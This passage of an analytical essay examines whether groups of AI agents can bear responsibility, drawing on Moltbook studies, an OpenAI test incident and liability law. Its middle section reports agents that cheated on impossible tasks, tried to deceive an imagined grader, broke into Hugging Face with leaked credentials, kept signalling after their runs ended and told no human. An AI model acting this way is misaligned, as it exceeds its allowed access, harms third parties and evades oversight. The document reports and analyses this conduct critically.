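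The same gap could undermine Li's main test of the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (Li doesn't reconcile the 36.9% with the 54.8%.) Li infers that the human-run agents came back first. But the gap alone would make any account that posted both before and after the shutdown look irregular.

The test is also weak because the forum had reset every agent's login, so a person had to log each one back in, including those that otherwise ran by themselves. The agents that returned early may have had attentive owners, who may still never have written posts for them. Elsewhere Li attributes the high share of regular accounts after the restart to scheduled agents, which needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. If the method counts as confirmed whichever kind of agent returns first, the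 shutdown doesn't test it.

Li also compared the timing with two other possible signs of human influence: the content of the posts, such as whether they advertised something, and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Li takes this to mean that the three signs capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since someone can schedule an advertisement to be posted every four hours. But without an association between the signs, the shutdown remains the main evidence that irregular timing indicates human involvement at all.

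The result about the six themes is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the first account for only four of them. If we picked four accounts at random from those with a score, the chance that none would look autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The first account to use a keyword also may not have written the post that became famous. A theme can also become less common because agents and people move on to other topics. Use of "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes this to a disruption of the forum's suggestions, not to the absence of human operators.

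Regular timing can show that an account is automated but not who chose its content, and irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote the posts. The typical account that Li counts as autonomous posted 11.3 times a day, although an agent that follows the forum's instructions can visit at most six times a day, so many of these accounts must have run on some other timer that a person had set. Li's evidence about comments also shows that a person can control automated accounts. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in the first part of the study, often within seconds of each other, and Li concludes that one person was running all four.

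The open database and the spam campaigns show that people were responsible for much of what appeared on Moltbook. But 54.8% is a poor estimate of their share, and the evidence that people wrote the manifestos is suggestive at best.

### Even if no human wrote them

Even if Li is wrong and every manifesto came from an agent that nobody had prompted, it wouldn't follow that "the AIs" had declared humanity obsolete.

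Few posts expressed hostility to humans. Li counted 0.43% before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. This count may well be too high, because the keywords included "humans are", which would also match "humans are kind", although it would miss a manifesto that avoided the keywords. Li also found that 118 of the hostile posts were identical, with the slogan "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", and all came from accounts with very irregular timing. Like the Mill Lane association, "AI Agents United" has few members, if any.

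A few accounts can easily look like a population on such a forum. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how accounts on Moltbook described their identity, found that these descriptions were concentrated in a small set of accounts. One account posted 6,384 times in fifteen days, or more than 400 times a day. The study didn't check whether the accounts were non-human.

The manifestos also fail the checks for a group's claim. Moltbook's users are a combination in Collins's sense, like the people in a pub. Their votes decide which posts appear at the top of the page, but nobody who votes is committed to going along with the result. Nobody authorised the manifestos' authors to speak for the rest, either. If a person typed a manifesto, the claim is that person's. If an agent produced it unprompted, we face the same question as with Nadia's panel, whether a program can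 make a claim. Either way, it is not a claim by the other 55,931 agents.

The other large study of Moltbook, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, from January to October. Collectively, the agents behaved much like people on Reddit or Twitter. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. One difference was in voting. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many.

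De Marzo and colleagues analyse human-driven and autonomous accounts together, so their results can't show how much of Moltbook was human. A human-like pattern could come from people behind the accounts, from models trained on human writing, or from a page that shows everyone the same popular posts. De Marzo and colleagues' record is longer than Li's, and it shows that Li studied an unusual period. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that.

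"Collective behaviour" here means a pattern in what many separate agents do. Rush-hour traffic has such patterns without any joint decision by the drivers. The agents on Moltbook barely talked to one another. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of its posts in return in about 1% of cases, according to Li, compared with 20–30% in human networks. De Marzo and colleagues found that discussions got wider as they grew but hardly any deeper, because most comments replied directly to the original post.

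### Agents that found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data. Perhaps 30–40% of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that they shared an internal system with other agents, and began leaving messages there.

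The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They report that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

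The agents soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive one. Some hoped to find clues about the grading at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online, and other agents then got deeper into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

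The agents were coordinating when they all did the same thing at once. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so the newcomer could work for longer. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators picked thirty agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The attack on Hugging Face had coordinators of its own, and this agent was not its main organiser.

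The agents also developed rules under which an agent could own a shared file or a piece of work, call a HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner didn't answer. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to put files there. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

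The group drew up its rules, a constitution of sorts, in less than a week, and they didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about forty seconds to veto it. Others ignored holds, and one complained that somebody reckless or malicious had changed its files. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that nobody could impersonate them.

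Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, for the benefit of what they called the collective. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent that had promised to take part reasoned, "We should obey collective", then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent seems to have gone ahead.

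The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers thought the imaginary grader would fail them anyway for having already seen the answer. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries that couldn't help them and set up devices to send the board information after their own runs had ended.

### Why they joined, and one that didn't

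Wijk and colleagues used AI programs to sort through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was growing fastest. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 were seeking information about the grading, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of other agents' work. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

Many agents knew that they were doing something wrong, or at least something nobody had asked for. The investigators found that some noted that their task didn't authorise them to attack Hugging Face, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack.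 This resembles the conformity experiments, in which models gave up correct answers after learning that others disagreed, although here the other agents were real.

At least one agent saw that another had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious, and refused to get involved. A second agent chose not to shut down or delete the company's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen access.

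On one occasion an agent's objection stopped another agent from acting. An agent had found a way to send email and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped it. The veto appears to have come from the same agent that had found the stolen login details and the first way into Hugging Face's systems, so it apparently objected to misleading a researcher but not to breaking into a company.

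No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. The investigators found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns with the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### How much the investigators could see

The evidence on how many agents took part and what they sent each other is fairly strong. Wijk and colleagues had the messages themselves and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But most records were missing a little of what the agent had done, and about 7% contained steps that the agents had faked, though as far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small tests.

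The evidence about motives and organisation is weaker. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents on the board. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They worry that its summaries make the agents look more coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. They also didn't have time to carefully check how it had classified the 100 agents' reasons.

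The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an internal OpenAI model that had supplied about 95% of the agents, and they weren't asked to find out how its training had led to this behaviour. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, an agent that obeyed the coordinator may have been following what it took for legitimate instructions rather than committing itself to a group. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

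### Was the board a group agent?

Some of the teams on the board came close to being what Collins calls a collective. A collective needs members who are committed to its decisions, a decision procedure distinct from any member's own thinking, and actions that count as the group's. The agent with the spare file followed more of a procedure than three friends do when choosing a restaurant. It held back because of a rule, looked for a precedent, and gave the others a chance to stop it.

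The attack is harder to describe in this way, because nobody seems to have decided on it. One agent posted the login details, another confirmed a way in, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join. There was no vote beforehand, and three quarters of the agents in the sample didn't mention an assignment. Coordinators then divided up the work, but most of the agents they organised had already chosen to take part.

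On Collins's classification, the 700 attackers were therefore probably a coalition, which has a shared goal but no procedure for making decisions as a whole. If each agent wanted only to pass its own test, though, they had 700 different goals, like bankers who each care about their own bank, and weren't a coalition. The agents that wrecked their own runs to find a method for everyone did share a goal. A coalition can't bear duties on Collins's view, so at most some of the teams within it could have had duties.

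The board was also fragile. Early on 12 July many of the runs stopped at the same time, including those of all the main organisers. The attack died down even before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. A university, by contrast, keeps going when its lecturers retire. But the agent that started the board had arranged for a successor, and a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. Four or five days may be too short to tell whether the group could have outlived its members.

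According to Collins, a group must also be able to take moral considerations into account to have moral duties. The veto on the email suggests that the board could do this through its procedures, since one agent's objection changed what another did. Such objections were rare, but they are also rare in corrupt companies, which we still think have duties. A sceptic will reply that the veto was only text of the kind a decent colleague might write. On Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account, none of the agents had a conscience, although several played characters who did. Shevlin's view leaves more room for the agents to have real, if limited, beliefs and intentions.

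Philosophers will therefore disagree about the board for reasons they already had. Narveson would say no group can literally be to blame, whoever its members are. De Haan would ask whether the board was a moral agent. Wringe would start from what a thoughtful person would say the group ought to do, which is much less clear for 700 programs than for people on a beach.

The attack doesn't support the strong claim that a group can have a duty when no member has any related duty. In the housing office, no official knew enough to suspect the boiler, but on the board, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. If such agents can have duties, those agents broke their own. If they can't, a collectivist has to explain how a group of 700 of them can have duties.

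### Do copies count as separate members?

About 95% of the agents on the board ran on one model, and most or all of the rest ran on another. Whether this means that the collective had only two members, or that it was one model talking to itself, depends on why we are counting.

To work out how the group made decisions, we should count each running agent separately. The agents had different tasks, budgets and information. They asked each other questions they couldn't answer themselves, and they disagreed. One joined the attack, while another refused. The agent that started the board and its successor shared a task as well as a model, but they ran at the same time and wrote to each other. Wijk and colleagues could usually match each name on the board to one agent. If we treated them all as one member, we couldn't explain why one agent waited for another's permission.

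For weighing what the group believed, the number is much smaller. Suppose we average *n* estimates that are equally accurate and whose errors have a correlation of *r*. The average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation on the board, but the imaginary grader suggests that it was high. Hundreds of agents accepted the same mistake, partly because they had read the same paper about the test and partly, it seems likely, because they were inclined to read it in the same way.

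Blame raises a different difficulty. When one human employee refuses to join in a fraud, we think better of her than of her colleagues, because we learn something about her from the refusal. The agent that refused ran on the same sort of model as the hundreds that joined. It may have refused because its situation differed in some way that mattered, or by chance, as when Nadia regenerates her panel and gets the opposite advice. If we ran the same agent again, it might join, so we learn mainly that the model sometimes refuses.

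This makes it reasonable to respond to the model rather than to each copy. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. If the agent that refused was a copy of this model, it was deactivated with the rest. Treating an innocent employee this way would be unjust, but it seems sensible here because the copies share whatever made most of them join. We can therefore count 1,200 participants in the board's decisions without accepting that each had a separate character to judge.

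On Moltbook, the model an agent runs on reveals little even about its character. Two agents on the same model can have personality files written by different owners, and Lewis's description implies that an owner can replace the model and keep the files. It makes more sense to count agents there by their files and history. But when one person runs 88 agents from the same template and they all post the same slogan, they should count as one.

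### Looking like a group and acting like one

Moltbook looked much more like a society than OpenAI's message board did. Its agents had names, personalities and a religion, and they wrote in ordinary English that anyone could read, while the messages on the board were strings of abbreviations that the investigators could hardly follow without help. Yet saying "we" on Moltbook seems to have committed nobody to anything, whereas an agent on the board might wait, hand over its work or give up its task because of what the others had said. Talk of a group is better evidence that the group exists when it changes what the speakers do.

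The evidence was also better in the OpenAI case. Researchers studying Moltbook had the posts but had to guess who or what produced them, so Li had to rely on when they were posted. Investigators at OpenAI knew which program had written nearly every message and could read the reasoning that came before it. With similar records from Moltbook, we could say who wrote the manifestos. If the investigators had only had the messages on the board, we might still be arguing about whether a person had organised the attack.

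Even with those records, it is unclear whether the board was an agent that could be responsible for anything. Hugging Face also can't get an apology or compensation from it, because most of the agents had stopped running by 13 July, the board had no money, and no one had the authority to speak for it.

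## Who answers for it: theories of AI responsibility and the law

If anyone pays for Hugging Face's losses from the break-in, it will be a company or a person, because a message board can't be made to pay. Philosophers were asking whether that would be fair long before any AI agent carried out a break-in.

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can know how it will behave and can control it. If a lift falls because its cable was too thin, the engineer should have chosen a thicker one. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and Matthias argued that at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. It would then be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be held responsible either.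 He concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

The stroke that Nadia's father had seems to fit. Nobody at the company wrote "We all agree that he should stop", and nobody could have predicted that the chatbot would write it that evening. But they could easily have predicted that a chatbot playing doctors would sometimes give dangerous advice. We blame a brewery that overfills its bottles for the cuts when one bursts, even though it couldn't tell which one would. People who release a machine they know they can't predict are likewise aware of the risk.

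Matthias therefore needs a harm that is surprising in kind, not just in detail. Suppose doctors had tested the panel for two years on thousands of questions, and it gave bad advice only when a question mentioned a certain brand of marmalade. Nobody could reasonably have checked for that. Even then there may be no responsibility gap, because the stroke, like the water committee's needless warning, might just be the result of a reasonable risk.

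### When a machine could answer as a company does

Christian List, who proved the voting theorem with Pettit, asked in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) whether AI systems could be responsible in the way that companies are. Both can pursue goals and change the world without being human. He and Pettit had earlier proposed three conditions for holding a group responsible:

1. It faces a choice between options that are morally better and worse.
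2. It can understand what makes them better or worse, and can get the evidence it needs to judge them.
3. It controls which option it takes.

List tentatively concludes that an AI system meeting such conditions could be responsible too.

Nadia's panel doesn't meet the conditions because its five doctors control nothing. If anything in her story meets them, it is the chatbot as a whole. It produces one recommendation rather than another, and it can give a sound explanation of why a stroke is worse than a bruise. Shanahan and colleagues would deny that this shows any understanding, while Shevlin might allow that it shows a little.

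A company also has members who can respond to blame, which the chatbot lacks even if it understands perfectly well. When a court fines a company, its directors change the testing rules to avoid another fine. Pettit's case for blaming groups relies on there being such members. If we blame the chatbot, the people who might respond are the developer's engineers, who aren't members of the chatbot.

A team of people and machines has a better chance of being responsible in the way a company is. Suppose two doctors at the clinic work with five copies of a model to decide what to tell each patient. To be responsible in that way, the team would have to settle the advice through a procedure, not just adopt one doctor's opinion. The procedure would also have to respond to moral considerations, for instance by letting anyone who notices a risk of serious harm block the advice. And somebody would have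 to be able to defend or withdraw the advice later.

All of this could be true even if the copies aren't committed to anything. An airline makes decisions partly through its booking system, but nobody thinks the system is a member of the airline. The responsible group would be the two doctors, or the whole clinic, and the copies would be part of how it decides. But if the doctors have to approve forty recommendations an hour, the team's procedure exists only on paper.

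List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability for them. A company can accept that liability today without knowing whether its chatbot understands anything.

### Everyone, the usual people, or the nearest person

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considers harm that arises from the combined actions of a network of people and programs, when no single action is wrong in itself. He proposes that everyone in the network who contributed should bear full responsibility by default, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. Noh defended a similar view in 2025. The impossibility theorem about people and machines doesn't affect the proposal, because several parties can each be fully responsible and responsibility isn't divided into shares.

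In Nadia's case, the network includes the company, its engineers, Nadia and her father. It is hard to believe that Nadia is fully responsible for the stroke if that means we may blame her as though she alone caused it. But Floridi borrows from strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, to give everyone in the network a reason to be careful. This works well for the company, which can test the panel before selling it. It works less well for Nadia, who may never ask a chatbot about her father's pills again. It doesn't work for a text generator, because it has nothing to lose.

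Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is a gap, because he thinks our existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to handle the new machines. Lawyers often take a similar view, at least about whom to sue. As Keith reports in *Panel* (2026), Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a meeting in Washington: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Nadia's father could sue for negligence, but he would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable precautions, and that this caused his stroke. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot's behaviour, including dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

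Existing law can deal with the father's case if the company was careless. If the company took reasonable care, his negligence claim fails, and he faces roughly the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the person operating an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the system instead of a person. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, wasn't blameless, since she had reportedly been watching a television programme. But the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian in time, and Uber had disabled the car's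 automatic emergency braking.

Nadia is the nearest human in her own case, since she asked for the panel and passed on its advice. At the clinic, it would be the doctor with forty recommendations to approve. The mock jurors who moved a machine's share of fault onto the user or the victim seem to have been doing what Elish describes. Her warning is a good reason to ask whether the doctor had the time and information to catch the mistake before blaming her, though it doesn't settle who is responsible.

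### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. A chatbot there told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that stated the policy correctly.

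Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. He records the airline as arguing that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This is broader than the argument often attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline didn't explain why it wouldn't be liable. Rivers took it to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

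He rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline is responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of it was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and the tribunal's fees.

The airline's argument would imply that no press officer can commit her company to anything. On Lackey's account, the chatbot resembles a bad spokesperson. Air Canada used it to answer questions about fares, and it answered one incorrectly, so the airline made the claim and was responsible for it. Agreement among five chatbots about the refund would not have changed the airline's responsibility, because all five would have been on the same website.

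The case doesn't establish that companies must pay for every mistake their chatbots make. Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But he didn't say what reasonable care would have involved, and his main reason was that the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one page more than another. A better-prepared airline might have described how it had tested the chatbot. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and a judge might think it less reasonable to rely on a chatbot about a blood-thinning drug than about a refund.

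### Characters and false accusations

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which spoke for the airline, many chatbots play characters who don't claim to speak for anyone. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which lets people talk to such characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to them, especially one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing in part that the characters' words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

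In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, if they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

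Product liability avoids the question of who is making a claim when a character speaks. An app designed to hold a child's attention can harm him by keeping him talking at midnight when he is distressed, even if nobody has asserted anything. Product liability also weakens the defence that the characters are fictional. The service displayed a reminder that everything they said was made up, but a disclaimer doesn't make a dangerous product safe.

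In a defamation suit, by contrast, the words themselves matter. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reader in the journalist's position couldn't reasonably have taken the output as fact, since the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the output was false. Walters also couldn't show that OpenAI had been at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

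Other suits have ended without a ruling on these points, such as the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta, which was settled in August 2025. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google because an automatic summary of search results included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Its case was stronger than Walters's because the company said customers had cancelled contracts. As of late 2025, no American court had found an AI company liable for defamation over its model's output.

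Suppose a chatbot tells the builder's customers that the Mill Lane Residents' Association has caught him stealing. The association still does not exist, and this time no resident wrote the accusation. The builder's claim would probably fail under the Georgia court's reasoning if the customers saw the warnings and checked. He would have a better chance if they believed the chatbot and cancelled their orders, but he would still have to show that the company was at fault.

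### The defence that California took away

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, has applied since January 2026. Under its operative text, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. An airline sued in California over harm allegedly caused by its chatbot, for example, can no longer use that defense.

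AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new kind of liability. Nadia's father would still have to prove negligence or a defective product. The company could still present evidence about what caused the stroke and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The Indian Express explains that a defendant can also argue that others share responsibility, so the company's lawyers could argue that Nadia was partly responsible.

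AB 316 therefore leaves Matthias's argument almost untouched. He argued that the makers couldn't have predicted what the machine would do, which is a claim about foreseeability, not that the machine was responsible instead of them. The court will ignore the company's claim that Dr Ek decided by herself, but it has to consider a claim that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, even though the lawyers may be describing the same events. To make the second claim, the company has to discuss its own tests.

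### Three companies and one cancelled prescription

AB 316 works best when there is one AI system and one obvious company behind it. Suppose instead that Nadia tells a health assistant made by company X about her father's bruises. The assistant chooses a drug-safety agent made by company Y and sends it a question. Y's agent replies HOLD, which at Y means a pharmacist should look at the prescription. X's assistant passes the reply to an ordering agent made by company Z, where HOLD means deliveries should stop. The pills stop coming, and her father has a stroke.

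Each agent did what its maker designed it to do, and no person chose this combination of agents. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* describes a general pattern in which harm comes from how the parts interact and rarely from one defective part. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, reviews the legal rules that might apply to three such companies and finds something missing from each.

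In American law, a company that supplies a sound component generally isn't liable for a danger in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in designing that product. The company that assembled the product is liable instead. Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes somebody chose the parts beforehand. Here the assistant chose them while it was running, so a court would have to decide whether X had assembled a product that nobody at X had seen. There is a decent argument that it had, because X decided to let its assistant choose. It would be harder to hold Y and Z liable. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim against Google continue because Google had allegedly helped build its models into the app, whereas Y and Z may never have heard of X's assistant.

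The rules on agency make employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Srinivasan thinks these rules require a principal who authorised the specific actions, and that this chain of authority breaks when AI agents delegate to other companies' agents. That overstates the requirement, since a delivery firm can be liable for a driver's speeding even if it told him never to speed. A more serious difficulty is that the firm is liable for a wrong the driver committed, whereas a program isn't a legal person and so can't commit a legal wrong for anyone else to answer for.

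Joint liability lets a victim recover all his losses from any one of several wrongdoers who caused the same injury. To use it, he needs evidence that each company contributed, and Srinivasan notes that companies often keep no record of what their agents tell one another. Courts have sometimes helped victims who lack such evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. But both hunters had been careless, and it isn't clear that anybody at X, Y or Z was.

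Srinivasan also complains that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence of autonomy. On a natural reading they all do, because each developed or used one of the systems. However, AB 316 doesn't settle how to divide the damages if each company blames the other two.

She recommends that regulators require a record of every exchange between agents and a way of tracing each agent to its developer. Records like these made it possible to work out what had happened at Hugging Face. In the prescription case, even a perfect record would show only that HOLD had two meanings, and we would still have to decide who should have noticed. She also suggests that the law could presume that the company whose agent did the delegating is mainly responsible, unless it proves otherwise. This is more useful here, because X is in the best position to test how its assistant interacts with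 unfamiliar agents, or to prevent those interactions.

Companies also try to assign responsibility by contract. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a note from the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's new terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If Y had accepted such terms, it might be unable to recover money from its provider. But the father never signed them, so they wouldn't normally prevent him from suing the provider.

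### Who should pay for the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is in one respect simpler than the prescription case, because only one company was behind its hundreds of participants. Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express. But on 29 September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, asking a Californian court to forbid it from letting its agents break into computers. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access knowingly or "in willful blindness". OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

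The group's lawyers have to rely on what the employees knew because laws against hacking usually require a particular state of mind. Several law firms note that no court has decided how to establish intent under the federal hacking statute when a program breaks in without anyone telling it to. A lawyer could try to attribute the agents' aims to OpenAI, as Lackey attributes a spokesperson's claim to a company. But Lackey denies that we can authorise someone to intend things for us, and nobody at OpenAI authorised this attack. It is easier to argue that people at OpenAI knew their agents might attack someone and chose not to look.

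California's suit followed on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects talk of rogue machines as science fiction. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and that it has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

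Ludwig would approve of this approach. Bonta looks for the people who wrote the manual, so he doesn't need to decide whether 700 agents formed a group or whether any of them could be responsible. He claims that OpenAI used unfair business practices, partly by misleading people about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance, roughly a harm to the community at large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on either claim by late November.

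OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. This defence could weaken its case, because if every laboratory's agents sometimes misbehave like this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the misbehaviour.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers, like any other manufacturer, should pay for harm from faulty products. Others preferred to rely on voluntary promises, and a hearing on 30 September ended without agreement (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes penalties for companies and executives, not for the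 agents its title mentions. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they didn't take reasonable precautions.

Under the bill, companies that run agents would be liable for knowingly running one that "recklessly causes" damage. Recklessness normally means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. If the word applies to the agent, a court would have to decide what the agent knew, which raises the philosophical question of whether an agent can know anything. If it applies to the company, legislators could make that explicit in the bill.

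### Wolves

Some agents may have no company behind them. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a framework for them based on medieval English law about animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone answers for them:

| | Low danger | High danger |
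| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone answers for it | Pomeranian | Pit bull |
| Nobody answers for it | Fox | Wolf |

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock compares AI systems to animals. Air Canada's chatbot was a Pomeranian. An AI system that helps decide which emergency patients doctors see first is a pit bull, so its owner should face stricter rules. The fox is an agent that offered code to a software project and spread false rumours about the volunteer who rejected the code. A wolf would be something like an agent that has no owner and empties people's cryptocurrency wallets.

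The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit the "wolves" category, although Harvard Magazine mentions them when discussing it. They had escaped, but everyone soon knew who owned them. P. A. Lopez, who runs the advocacy group AI Rights Institute, points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that California could sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez worries more about an agent that earns its own money, copies itself to a rented server and can't be traced, but says nobody has documented one yet.

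Even the fox probably had an owner in some sense, because somebody must have started it. The volunteer may only have lacked the owner's name. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions. A bank could then refuse to deal with an agent without a tag. This wouldn't stop an agent from posting rumours on an open forum, but it might keep untagged agents away from money.

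For agents that nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests a legal status like a company's, so that victims could sue them. He also proposes compensation funds and insurance pools paid for by the industry. The pools seem to provide most of the protection, because a victim who wins a case against an agent with no money gets nothing, whereas a pool could pay him without anyone deciding that the agent is a person. An article published by the Future of Life Institute notes that when people knowingly leave a company without enough money to cover its debts, its creditors can sometimes pursue the owners. Victims of an ownerless agent would not have that option.

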